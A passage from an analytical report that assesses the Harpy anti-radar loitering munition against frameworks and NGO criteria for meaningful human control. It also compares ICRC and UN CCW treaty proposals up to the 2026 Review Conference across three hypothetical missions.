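Rules that vary with context grade the Harpy more harshly than the SIPRI–ICRC report does. They require different levels of human control for different missions, but Amoroso and Tamburrini describe their default as "unambiguously restrictive". The rules forbid anything states have not expressly agreed to allow. The SIPRI–ICRC report has no such default, so an assessor can accept an unsupervised attack if the user is certain enough that civilians are safe.

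The two frameworks are more alike than their verdicts, because both allow exceptions when the limits on area and time are tight. The SIPRI–ICRC report requires those limits to make the user certain about the effects, while Amoroso and Tamburrini require them to make the choice of target a human one.

HARM shows why a critic might prefer the test of certainty. A crew that fires HARM at a radar it has selected is at L1, even if it saw the signal only seconds earlier and knows nothing about the site. The planner of mission A may have studied the site for weeks, yet that attack fails the rules. This looks backwards if attacks are judged by what the planner knows. A defender of the rules can reply that HARM's short flight leaves the site far less time to change. That is a good reason to want someone to check the site again in mission A, but a weaker one if mission A's crew launches from nearby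 and has recent pictures.

### What would an override link change?

A link that let an operator abort the attack would move the Harpy from L5 to L4. That would help under the SIPRI–ICRC measures, but it would not change the result for any of the three missions under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, because they accept L4 only for defence.

The 2019 report's main text limits L4 to "exclusively defensive functions", and its examples are all weapons that stop incoming threats. A user might argue that the Harpy is defensive because it protects friendly aircraft from air defences, and the report's summary does mention defending human-occupied vehicles. But the report treats some defences leniently because an attack may leave only a split second to respond, and that reason does not apply to a six-hour search over enemy territory.

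Other bodies would give an abort link more weight. Amoroso and Tamburrini read the ICRC's 2021 proposal as accepting L4 for attacks on objects. They also cite a French defence ethics committee's guidelines, which would accept a weapon if commanders set its target, area and time limits in advance and designers built in emergency deactivation. A Harpy with a boundary and an abort link seems to meet both conditions. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt this is enough, partly because people whose only job is to override a machine tend to trust it too much.

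The table shows the derived verdict for each kind of link.

| Link | Level | Mission A | Mission B | Mission C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | L5 | Fails, but arguable | Fails | Fails |
| Operator can abort | L4 | Fails, but arguable | Fails | Fails |
| Operator must approve | L3 | Passes, if states agree on the exception | Fails, unless the area is confirmed empty of civilians | Fails |
| Operator chooses the target | L1 or L2 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

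"Passes" means only that the attack reaches the required level. Someone who chooses a target in mission C still has to decide whether a strike in or near a city would be proportionate.

The last row implies that a data link for choosing targets improves a weapon's grade more than one for cancelling attacks. IAI was once developing a Harpy with a data link, and Watts and Bode describe the link's purpose as remote target designation. If an operator used it to assign each Harpy to a particular emitter, the attack would reach L1 or L2 even if nobody could abort it afterwards.

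The operator also needs enough information to choose or approve well. Amoroso and Tamburrini require a weapon to present its data in terms people can understand and to explain why it proposes an attack. The explanation should be easy to provide, since the Harpy's computer could list the frequency and pulse rate that matched its library. But the operator could not tell from those numbers whether there was a clinic next to the radar. An operator who saw only "match" and pressed a button would have the nominal control that Article 36 warned about. The upgrade would therefore need a camera or live pictures from another aircraft. With a camera and an operator who approves each strike, the Harpy would be very close to IAI's existing Mini Harpy.

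### Do other context-based models agree?

They agree about mission C but not about mission A. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviewed official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 and combined their common features into a model with five elements:

- awareness, which means knowing the weapon and the situation around the target
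- weaponeering, or choosing and setting up a suitable weapon for the attack
- context control, or limiting the conditions in which the weapon operates
- predictability
- accountability

The elements build on one another. Awareness guides the choice of weapon and the limits on its use. Awareness and those limits make the weapon's effects predictable, and all of this makes it possible to hold someone accountable. A peer reviewer of the article raised the idea that predictability and accountability are goals of control rather than parts of it. On that view, the user exercises control through awareness, the choice of weapon and the limits on its use.

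The user in mission A can do all of that before launch, so the mission probably passes. Mission B is weaker on awareness, because the user doesn't know where the radars will be, and weaker on context control, because the area is large. Sending a Harop instead would be a remedy under weaponeering. Mission C fails because a user cannot predict who will be near a radar in a city hours later. These verdicts are derived, and the one on mission A is open to challenge. None of the five elements is a power to stop an attack, but one failure of awareness that Kwik lists is a controller knowing too little about the surroundings to intervene correctly, which assumes that intervention is sometimes possible.

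The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) takes a position closer to Amoroso and Tamburrini's. Its concept of human control has two components, understanding the situation and having options to intervene, which apply to both a weapon's design and its use. In a 2019 statement, the panel argued that the same function can need different kinds of control in different contexts. Its example was a counterattack on the source of enemy fire, which requires someone to understand the situation there and make a legal judgement before using force.

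A Harpy attack resembles that counterattack, because the weapon also traces something to its source. In mission A, a person can understand the situation at the source and make the legal judgement before launch. In missions B and C, nobody knows where the source will be. The Harpy's design gives its user some options, such as the boundary and the library, but no way to intervene after launch. Mission A passes if cancelling before launch counts as an option to intervene in use, and otherwise it fails here as well.

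iPRAW's *Focus on Human Control* (2019) connects human decisions to the legal concept of an attack, so the dispute over when a Harpy attack begins matters here too. ICRAC welcomed the panel's distinction between control by design and control in use, but added that responsibility for using force ultimately lies in the specific context of use.

### Why an autonomy score is not a control score

There does not appear to be a published numerical score for comparing the Harpy's autonomy with that of other weapons. The best-known attempt to score weapons this way is a dataset by the political scientist Heather Roff. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) reports that diplomats usually mentioned only two or three deployed weapons that seemed autonomous, including the Harpy. The ICRC wanted more data, and Roff compiled information on 284 weapon systems.

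She selected major manufacturers from the five largest arms-exporting countries: the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France. Israel was not among them, so the sample did not include the Harpy. Watts and Bode's catalogue includes the Harpy but describes its features without scoring them.

Roff and Moyes (2017), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, give a count of 256 systems and list 15 key variables. Fourteen are coded 0 or 1, according to whether the weapon has a capability such as homing or learning. The other, fire control, runs from 0 to 4. Roff combined most of the variables into three indices with a maximum of 1.0:

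- self-mobility, which covers movement, persistence, navigation and homing
- self-direction, which covers finding, identifying and ranking targets
- self-determination, which covers the decision to attack, sharing information automatically, setting goals, changing goals and learning

Each index is a weighted sum, scaled so that a weapon with every capability scores 1.0. If x stands for each 0 or 1 and w for its weight, the formula is:

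index = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

This trial coding of the Harpy is the report's own, not Roff's. The Harpy moves, stays in the air, navigates and homes by itself, so all four self-mobility variables are 1 and the index is 1.0 whatever the weights. For self-determination, it gets a 1 for the decision to attack and a 0 for the other four variables, because nothing published suggests that it shares information automatically, sets or changes its own goals, or learns. Assuming equal weights, its self-determination score is 1/5, or 0.2.

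Nobody has any control over a Harpy after launch, so the 0.2 on its own could mislead a reader into thinking that people keep most of the control. The score is low because the Harpy is simple, but a simple weapon can still attack without human approval. The 1.0 for self-mobility would mislead in the opposite direction, because a Harop could get the same score while its operator picks every target.

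Adding an abort link would move the Harpy from L5 to L4 but would probably leave all three scores unchanged, since the Harpy would keep all its capabilities. This is consistent with Roff and Moyes, who present the indices as a way to show trends and relative differences in capabilities, and with Conn, who treats human control as a separate question.

The scores are also the same for missions B and C, because both use the same weapon. Even a level from L1 to L5 has to be compared with what the mission requires before it counts as a grade. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, Iron Dome at L4 is acceptable when it shoots down rockets, but a Harpy at L4 would fail in missions B and C.

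## What do NGO criteria say about it?

Campaigners who write about human control seldom use scores or levels. Article 36, a British NGO, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Its criteria concern what people know about an attack, when they decide on it, and who is accountable for the result. Other NGOs have mostly described or classified the Harpy without grading its use.

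### Article 36's four elements

In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a paper for a UN meeting in April 2016, Article 36 proposed four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time
- accountability

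Each element has to be sufficient, so excellent technology cannot make up for a user who knows too little about the area. The paper does not mention the Harpy, and the grades here are derived from its text.

The Harpy does well on technology. Article 36 calls a technology predictable if people can expect it to respond in certain ways, reliable if it rarely fails and does no harm when it does, and transparent if its users can understand how it works. The Harpy's fixed signal library makes it predictable and transparent in this sense. Reliability is harder to judge because IAI publishes no failure rates.

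Article 36, however, holds that predictability depends mainly on how a technology interacts with its surroundings, so, like the ICRC, it does not treat simple software as enough to make a weapon predictable.

The second element therefore concerns what the user knows. The user needs to know what the attack is meant to achieve, what harm to avoid, which objects the weapon will treat as targets and how large its explosion is, and to understand the area. Article 36 argues that in equally complex environments, a larger area or a longer search always means less control, because people come and go and the commander's intentions may change after launch.

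This argument puts the three missions in order without any numerical limit. Mission A leaves its user the most control, and mission C, with its more complex surroundings, leaves the least. The argument leaves some comparisons open, such as one between a long search over open water and a short one over farmland, because Article 36 accepts that people may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land.

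The Harpy does worst on timely judgement. Article 36 wants a person to judge the information and choose to activate the weapon while the information is still good. A Harpy's operator last makes that choice at launch. For weapons that operate for longer periods, the NGO adds that "some capacity for timely intervention" may be necessary. The word "may" leaves room for mission A's half-hour search, but a six-hour search seems unlikely to qualify. A strict reader could fail mission A too, because Article 36 interprets the law in the same paper as requiring a capacity to cancel or suspend an attack.

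Accountability depends more on the armed force than on the munition. Article 36 wants it to cover the commander, the people who make and maintain the weapon, and those who supply the information. An armed force could record who chose each library entry and drew the boundary. But the Harpy destroys itself along with any onboard record of the signal it matched, and no published source describes a data link that transmits that record first. Investigators might therefore learn what the crew ordered but not why the weapon attacked that emitter.

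| Element | Mission A | Mission B | Mission C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Met, if tests confirm IAI's description | Met, on the same condition | Partly met, because many civilian radars are nearby |
| Information | Met, if someone has checked the site recently | Not met, unless the user knows the whole area very well | Not met |
| Judgement and intervention | Met, but arguable | Not met | Not met |
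| Accountability | Depends on the armed force | Depends on the armed force | Depends on the armed force |
| Overall | Passes, if the armed force keeps proper records | Fails | Fails |

### One attack or several?

Article 36 insists on control over individual attacks because the law requires people to judge each attack. If a whole operation counted as one attack, a commander could approve it on broad expectations even though some strikes within it would be unlawful. The NGO fears that autonomous weapons will encourage people to stretch the meaning of "attack" this way. Human Rights Watch (2016) adopted the phrase "over individual attacks" when it argued for a pre-emptive ban.

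Article 36 says a machine must not proceed from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. A single Harpy cannot do so because it has only one warhead. The Harpy NG comes closest to breaking this rule when it switches to its secondary target without a new human decision, but a person chose that target, and the first search has ended without a strike.

The problem returns when the search area is wide. Article 36 accepts that one attack can include several explosions, for example against a group of fighting vehicles in a bounded area that the commander knows. Its later work on target profiles adds that users should not merge distinct military objectives into one. Two mobile radars 40 km apart in mission B look like distinct objectives, so a user who launches twelve Harpys against any radar in the area has arguably merged them.

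Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective. Lawyers disagree about whether a class of targets can be specific enough (SIPRI, 2023). If it can, "enemy air-defence radars in this area" is a specific objective, and mission B passes this test. If not, mission B has no specific objective when the crew launches the weapon. Mission A passes either way because the user has chosen one radar.

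### What falls within the target profile?

Article 36's *Target profiles*, an August 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes, examines human control by looking at the role of the weapon's sensor. Moyes distinguishes weapons by what the commander specifies. A commander using an artillery shell specifies where and when force will be applied, whereas one using a mine or a missile-defence system specifies a kind of thing, and sensor readings determine the time and place.

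A footnote adds an intermediate category for weapons that home in on a particular object or radar signal selected by a person. A HARM fired at a radar its crew has selected belongs there, while the Harpy belongs with weapons that attack a type of target. The two would be in different categories even if they flew for the same length of time.

A target profile only approximates what the commander wants to hit. Moyes gives the example of anti-vehicle mines that explode under 150 kg. Researchers at Loughborough University found that a skipping child can press down harder than that. Similarly, decoys and friendly radars of the same model as the Harpy's targets can match its target profile.

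Moyes argues that commanders need to know what will trigger the weapon in practice, including things they don't want to hit, though he does not expect them to memorise sensor values. Knowing what will trigger it depends on good testing. He describes a weapon that recognises the heat of vehicle engines in general. If engineers tested it only on armoured vehicles, they would have no basis for telling commanders that it attacks only armoured vehicles. For the same reason, a buyer of the Harpy should ask IAI for test results from airport and ship radars.

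Moyes is wary of adding a second list, of things to avoid. With such a list, a Harpy could hold back when it detected an airport radar near its target or, if it had a camera, when it recognised a red cross. The law presumes that people are civilians in cases of doubt, but a list protects only what the sensor recognises. Two interacting lists would also be harder to predict than one, and commanders might trust them enough to attack places they would otherwise avoid.

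Moyes therefore suggests that, when making legal judgements, users should not rely on a weapon to avoid incidental harm. Sari counted automatic break-off as one possible way to handle proportionality. Under Moyes's suggested rule, break-off could be an extra safeguard but could not make mission C pass.

### Bans on weapons and limits on their use

Moyes (2019), in *Autonomy in weapons systems*, supports banning all systems that use sensors to identify people as targets, as well as systems too complex for anyone to control meaningfully, including some whose target profiles come from machine learning. In the accompanying summary, *A structure for regulating ‘autonomy’ in weapons systems*, he proposes that positive obligations should govern the rest.

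A ban rules out the weapon itself, while an obligation rules out only the uses that fail to meet it. The Harpy results below are derived from this structure and the more detailed proposals of August 2019.

| Criterion | What a failure condemns | Result for the Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| The profile does not represent people | The weapon | Passes |
| The profile does not change during use | The weapon | Passes, on the published design |
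| Users can understand what the profile matches | The weapon, if its design makes this impossible; otherwise the use | Passes, if the maker shares adequate test results |
| Civilian objects that match the profile are not mixed with military ones | The use | Mission C fails if any of its civilian radars match |
| Area and duration allow the commander to make the required legal judgements | The use | Mission A passes; missions B and C fail |
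| The judgement is recent enough to be relevant | The use | Mission A passes if the crew has fresh information; missions B and C fail |

The ban on targeting people protects those whom a sensor might mistake for lawful targets. Brehm's *Targeting people* (2019) notes that the law protects people who are unconscious, wounded or surrendering. The Harpy falls outside this ban because its library describes radars. Its strikes can still kill radar crews, but Moyes distinguishes his objection to profiling people from an objection to any harm they suffer from an attack.

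The Harpy falls outside the ban, but an assessor still has to judge each attack by its area, duration and timing, and by how well the user understands the target profile. Missions B and C fail this assessment.

Stop Killer Robots (2025) describes its second ban differently. Besides antipersonnel systems, the coalition wants to prohibit systems that "do not allow for meaningful human control", which could include simple weapons as well as complex ones. If the phrase means weapons that nobody could use with meaningful control, the Harpy probably escapes the ban because of mission A. If meaningful control always requires a way to intervene, the original Harpy and the NG would be banned whatever the mission. Treaty drafters would have to specify which meaning they intend.

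The Mini Harpy shows why an assessor needs to look at both the target profile and the operator's role. IAI advertises automatic search and engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types". This may be sales language, but taken literally it describes a much broader target profile than a library of air-defence radars. The Mini Harpy does better than the Harpy on intervention, but it could do worse on target profiles, depending on how its user programs it.

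### What have NGOs published about the Harpy by name?

In *Losing Humanity* (November 2012), Human Rights Watch listed the Harpy among the precursors to fully autonomous weapons, alongside a South Korean sentry robot and two experimental combat aircraft. It concluded that these systems were "not, at least yet, fully autonomous" because humans still controlled the decisions to use lethal force.

That conclusion fits the sentry robot better than the Harpy. Human Rights Watch reported that the robot could not fire without a human command, but it described the Harpy as flying to its patrol area, seeking hostile radar signals and destroying a target, without mentioning an operator. Human Rights Watch also wrote that all the systems in that part of the report would be able to target humans, which the Harpy's radar seeker is not designed to do. The classification was probably a generalisation about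 a mixed group of systems, and it conflicts with IAI's description of the Harpy.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. The Harpy appears to meet that definition, which would conflict with the NGO's 2012 classification, but this is an inference, not a published reclassification. The group's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) still presents the loss of meaningful human control as the central concern, so anyone citing the 2012 classification should give its date.

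In November 2017, PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that co-founded the campaign, gave the Harpy its own entry in *Where to draw the line* (Slijper, 2017), a briefing on weapons that can select and attack targets with automated functions. Slijper quotes IAI's description of a "fire and forget" autonomous weapon. He mentions an operator and an option to abort in the next entry, on the Harop, but not in the Harpy entry.

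PAX wanted a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but Slijper said that it drew no conclusions from the apparent levels of human control in the listed systems. He also warned that manufacturers sometimes write "autonomous" when "automated" would be more accurate. His quotation from IAI therefore does not show that PAX judged the Harpy to be an AWS or thought states should ban it.

Two later PAX reports help explain its approach. *Slippery Slope* (2019) observes that some of the systems it covers had been in use for years without causing major legal or ethical issues, but risked losing meaningful human control as their autonomy increased. The passage does not name those systems, so it can't be read as approval of the Harpy. *Increasing complexity* (2023) recommends considering how possible rules would apply to existing systems, which is a good reason to test the Harpy against such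 rules.

Stop Killer Robots set up Automated Decision Research in 2021 as its monitoring and research team. One of the team's first outputs was a survey of ten weapons, which Daan Kayser wrote in conjunction with PAX in December 2021 and Stop Killer Robots published. Its entry on the Mini Harpy mentions the Harpy only as one of the two weapons whose capabilities the Mini Harpy combines. Kayser thought the Mini Harpy's "fully autonomous" option most likely meant attacking without human approval, which is how the Harpy normally works. He did not claim that all ten weapons were autonomous.

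| Organisation | Date | How it treats the Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | November 2012 | A precursor, not yet fully autonomous |
| PAX | November 2017 | An example of increasing autonomy, with no verdict on human control |
| Stop Killer Robots and Automated Decision Research, with PAX | December 2021 | A comparison in the Mini Harpy entry, with no classification |

None of these entries calls the Harpy unacceptable or proposes a rule just for it. In an undated FAQ, Stop Killer Robots writes that there are no verified reports yet of the use of weapons that choose a target, and decide where and when to attack, without human approval. The Harpy's decades in service don't contradict this, because IAI's claim of success in combat remains unverified.

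### Where do the NGOs disagree?

NGOs disagree first about whether existing weapons belong in the debate. In 2012, Human Rights Watch focused on the fully autonomous weapons it expected in the future. Article 36 prefers a broad category that includes existing weapons, from landmines to missile defences, and then asks which need a ban and which need limits. The Harpy clearly belongs in that category, but inclusion alone does not make a weapon unacceptable.

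The NGOs also give different reasons for objecting. Slijper says PAX objects mainly on ethical grounds, because a machine should never make life-or-death decisions. If choosing to hit a crewed radar is such a decision, the objection covers the Harpy even in mission A. Article 36's ban does not cover it there, because the ban applies only when the target profile describes people. ICRAC's framework is also stricter than Article 36's four elements, since it requires a person to approve or choose the target unless an exception applies.

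### Are the criteria too vague to use?

Article 36's proposed rule would limit area and duration so that commanders can meet their legal obligations, but a commander planning mission B could fairly complain that the NGO never says how large an area is too large. Article 36 itself says the law does not settle how much a commander needs to know. In its example of a group of fighting vehicles, as the group spreads over a wider area, the commander at some point knows too little to make a reasonable legal judgement, but Article 36 does not say where that point is.

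Article 36 replies that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" would be just as vague as "meaningful" until states agreed on what human control requires, and that the purpose of the phrase "meaningful human control" is to get them to work that out. Moyes adds that states can regulate how weapons function, and what users must understand and manage, without first agreeing on a definition of human control. He thinks numerical limits on the number and scale of strikes would perhaps inevitably be arbitrary, and he prefers general principles at this stage.

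That is a good argument against setting a single limit for every weapon and place. A limit of 100 square kilometres would let a Harpy search a town but not a slightly larger stretch of empty sea. But a launch crew cannot negotiate what "sufficient" means before each mission, and two careful assessors could still disagree about mission B if its user had unusually good information.

Arbitrary numerical limits can also be useful. Moyes notes that the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons partly because they contain a limited number of submunitions, which the convention sets at fewer than ten. There is no moral difference between nine and ten, but a manufacturer can count the submunitions. A limit only for anti-radar loitering munitions, such as one hour between the last check of the area and the end of the search, would also be arbitrary, but a launch crew would know whether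 it had complied.

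## Would proposed treaty rules ban the Harpy, restrict it or leave it alone?

The main treaty proposals would restrict the Harpy rather than ban it, and none of them is law. In November 2026, states gave themselves two more years to write an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding. No proposal names the Harpy, so every verdict here on the weapon or one of its missions is inferred from the proposals' text.

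Most of the proposals have two tiers, prohibiting autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully or that states find unacceptable and allowing the rest with conditions. Article 36 proposes one version, a mixture of bans and obligations, and the ICRC has promoted another since 2021.

Landmine treaties are a precedent. According to the ICRC's position paper, states restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996. In 1997 most of them banned anti-personnel mines, but not anti-vehicle mines.

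A 1907 Hague convention is a closer precedent for restricting the Harpy. It requires certain sea mines to become harmless once their user loses control of them, within an hour at most for drifting mines. If that one-hour limit applied to the Harpy, it would start at launch. Mission A's half-hour search would leave 30 minutes for the outward flight, so the crew would have to launch from within 60 km. Missions B and C would exceed the limit by at least five hours. The ICRC does not propose such a limit for loitering munitions, but the convention shows that states can agree on a specific time limit.

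### What would the ICRC prohibit and restrict?

The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. Like Article 36's ban, this would not cover the Harpy. The ICRC also wants to prohibit unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. Its examples are some kinds of swarm and weapons that use machine learning, and the Harpy appears to fit neither description.

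However, the ICRC adds that a weapon can be unpredictable because of "the circumstances and manner of use", so the prohibition can also cover a simple weapon used in the wrong place. It describes two indiscriminate attacks on military vehicles. In one, the user activates the weapon where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. In the other, the user doesn't know what else might trigger it. With radars as the targets, the second example would describe mission C unless the user had test results for airport and ship radars. With good results, the mission might avoid the prohibition, but it would still have to meet the restrictions.

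The ICRC would restrict all other autonomous weapons through a combination of measures:

- targets that are military objectives by nature
- limits on duration and area
- limits on scale, including the number of engagements
- use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present
- supervision and timely deactivation, "to the maximum extent feasible"

The Harpy meets the restriction on targets by design. The restriction on civilian presence decides missions B and C. Mission B fails because its area is thinly populated, even if the expected harm is very small. Read literally, the same restriction would rule out mission A if a civilian power line crossed the box, which is probably stricter than the ICRC intends.

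The ICRC's paper contains arguments on both sides about weapons like the Harpy. It treats attacks on radars as less risky than attacks on most other objects, but it also lists "offensive" systems such as loitering munitions among the trends that could erode existing limits. Its discussion of proportionality uses the example of autonomous loitering weapons attacking enemy radars. If the strikes are part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, the user may judge each strike's military advantage in light of the whole attack.

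This makes it easier to justify a strike on a minor radar, but the user must still anticipate the civilian harm from every possible strike. The ICRC also insists that the whole attack be a finite event with defined limits. A half-hour search timed to protect an air raid fits that description better than a six-hour wait for any radar to appear.

### Must someone always be able to switch it off?

The words "to the maximum extent feasible" matter more to the Harpy than anything else in the ICRC's list. Going by IAI's description of the original Harpy and the Harpy NG, a treaty that always required a means of deactivation would ban all use of both.

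Amoroso and Tamburrini read the ICRC's 2021 proposal as accepting attacks on objects at L4, where a person can still abort. The current edition of the ICRC paper, dated December 2025 and apparently put online in March 2026, is more lenient. It accepts a weapon without human supervision or a means of deactivation if these are not feasible and the weapon has an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism. This is the most important difference between the two positions for anti-radar weapons.

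Users and assessors could disagree about what is feasible. In the context of precautions, the ICRC takes "feasible" to mean practically possible given both humanitarian and military considerations. IAI sells the Harop with an abort function, and the Harpy NG uses the same airframe, so linking the Harpy NG to an operator is technically possible. An air force could argue that the enemy would jam the link. But the ICRC says the duty to take precautions may require choosing a weapon that allows intervention, so a force that also owned Harops would struggle to show that supervision was not feasible.

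If a link really is not feasible, the NG's programmed crash probably counts as self-destruction, provided that it works reliably. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the ICRC asks for an additional backup, so that the weapon stops functioning as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves the purpose for which the user launched it. A Harpy might not meet this requirement, because it would keep searching if a ceasefire began in the second hour of mission B.

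Self-destruction is also a poor substitute for deactivation because it protects only people who arrive after the search has ended.

### What did the UN expert group write?

States have negotiated mainly in the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems. It works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. From 2024 to 2026 the Group worked on a draft that its chair kept revising. The Group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains wording on which it had provisionally reached consensus.

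The December text covers the Harpy. It characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system counts even if a person sets the target's parameters, as the Harpy's user does through the library. It also counts even if someone can use it to destroy objects without killing anyone.

The text leaves room for states to exclude "certain types of systems" later, which is the most likely way for a treaty to leave the Harpy alone. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, many delegations arguing for a broad characterisation pointed out that a treaty can cover a system without banning it.

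The general prohibition probably does not cover the Harpy. It applies to weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or "otherwise incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" (international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict). A weapon with even one realistic lawful use is not prohibited, and mission A appears to be such a use. For the same reason, the clause on manufacture and transfer would not stop IAI from making or exporting the Harpy.

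Another rule prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL in the circumstances", so whether the Harpy breaks it depends on the mission. Mission C almost certainly breaks it, for the same reason it failed the certainty test in the 2020 control measures.

The restrictions are looser than the ICRC's. States "should" ensure human judgement and control through measures such as limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can "adequately" anticipate and control the effects. Mission B has limits on time and area, so it could be said to comply, but those limits could also be judged too wide to be adequate. The text also calls for a "defined perimeter" to minimise the likelihood of harm to civilians, whereas the ICRC would require civilians to be absent.

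Under the clause on stopping the weapon, states should ensure that someone can deactivate the system in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism such as self-destruction. Because of the "and/or", a state that wanted to keep its Harpys could meet only one of these conditions and still comply with the clause.

| Wording | Derived result for the Harpy NG |
|---|---|
| Deactivation required in every case (hypothetical) | Fails in every mission |
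| Deactivation where feasible, otherwise self-destruction or self-neutralisation (ICRC's list of limits) | Passes if a link is not feasible and the programmed crash is reliable |
| The same, with a backup that stops the weapon once its purpose has gone (ICRC's discussion of precautions) | Doubtful |
| Deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or a similar mechanism (December 2025 UN text) | Passes if the programmed crash counts |

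The result is less certain for the original Harpy, because the evidence for a programmed crash concerns the NG.

Under the December text, states should also review any change to an existing weapon that significantly affects how it identifies targets. IAI made such a change when it extended the NG's seeker to lower frequencies. A similar change today would therefore call for a new legal review, although states could keep the results secret.

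### What changed before the Group adopted its report?

The Group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, describes the text as non-binding and says Washington sought flexibility on human judgement. Several changes made after December affect the Harpy.

The December text limited the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objects", a vaguer term than "military objectives by nature". The July draft of the final report had no such limit. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), published in August, the ICRC asked states to restore the limit with the stricter wording. It argued that objects that are military by nature are much less likely to have become civilian by the time of the strike than, for example, a bus that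 briefly carried soldiers.

The Harpy would comply with the ICRC's restriction on targets, so removing that restriction doesn't directly help it. The change mainly helps weapons aimed at vehicles or buildings that are only sometimes military. It also means the Harpy's narrow class of targets, its strongest point under most frameworks, would count less in its favor.

The July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted version dropped these terms after states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes. The requirement would have given buyers a reason to demand data on how often the Harpy mistakes civilian radars for targets.

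The adopted version also dropped references to design and development, and the Harpy's lack of an abort link is a design choice. A rule about use applies to the commander, who can refuse to launch a Harpy but can't add an abort link. According to Human Rights Watch, the text still affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement.

According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, the chair also said that the characterisation of autonomous weapons depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose. On his reading, the text covers a system that itself chooses which objects to attack within a class of targets. He distinguished such a class from a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation.

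The text is better read as covering the Harpy in all three missions. In missions B and C, the weapon clearly chooses a target within a class. Mission A is less clear because the user has picked a single radar. But the Harpy would attack any matching radar inside the box, and it can choose within a class whether or not the user relies on that ability.

### Missions A, B and C

The table compares the ICRC's proposal with the December 2025 UN text.

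| Mission | ICRC proposal | December 2025 UN text |
|---|---|---|
| A | Allowed, if a link is not feasible and self-destruction works | Allowed, if the programmed crash counts |
| B | Not allowed, unless the area is empty of civilians | Arguable; depends on what "adequately" means |
| C | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Mission A also needs the same boundary, time limit and recent information as under the 2020 control measures.

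The changes reported in 2026 probably do not alter the UN column. The July draft kept the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, so mission C still fails. Removing the terms on predictability and reliability may have made mission B slightly easier to defend, but its main weakness is the user's knowledge of the area, which already matters under the law of armed conflict.

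### What did the Review Conference agree?

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a treaty. The parties instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the experts may recommend a binding protocol, but the mandate does not commit states to one.

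Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that their effort fell short and that any party can block a proposal because the CCW decides by consensus. Majority support was therefore not enough. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 70 of the convention's parties already favoured negotiations.

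A News reported that the ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for a binding instrument. The ICRC also noted that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before in a UN General Assembly committee.

The conference did not settle whether users must always be able to deactivate an autonomous weapon, how long one may search, or whether civilians may be in the area. A state that owns Harpys therefore has no new treaty obligation. It must still follow the law of armed conflict, which mission C would almost certainly violate.

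### What have Israel and the Harpy's other users said?

The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists Israel, the United States and Russia among the arms-producing states that opposed binding commitments in November. CNA's account names the United States and Russia but not Israel, so the evidence about Israel is weak. Opposing a binding treaty also doesn't necessarily mean rejecting a particular limit. Israel could require an abort link as national policy but oppose a treaty that imposes one, or it could oppose both.

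Turkey, which Watts and Bode list as a user, gave a more detailed position in the session on 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, it was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations. It said references to human control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It also opposed treating the Group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

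Turkey added that one of the clauses on human control did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters a person had already authorised. That could describe a Harpy searching for radars, since its user authorises the search area and radar library before launch. But Turkey's examples were self-protection and navigation, and it mentioned neither the Harpy nor attacks on radars. Its statement shows that it would resist a rule requiring constant control, but does not show that it would reject an abort link or a limit on search time.

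At a preparatory meeting in September, China welcomed the experts' report and supported the continued development of rules within the CCW, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. China did not say which limits it would accept.

India, South Korea and Chile are also parties to the CCW, and none of them blocked the September report. Consensus requires only that no party formally objects, and a state can let a non-binding text pass because it expects the text to have no effect. Their silence is therefore not evidence that they would accept or oppose a ban on mission B.

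## Why do some assessors accept the Harpy while others say it crosses a line?

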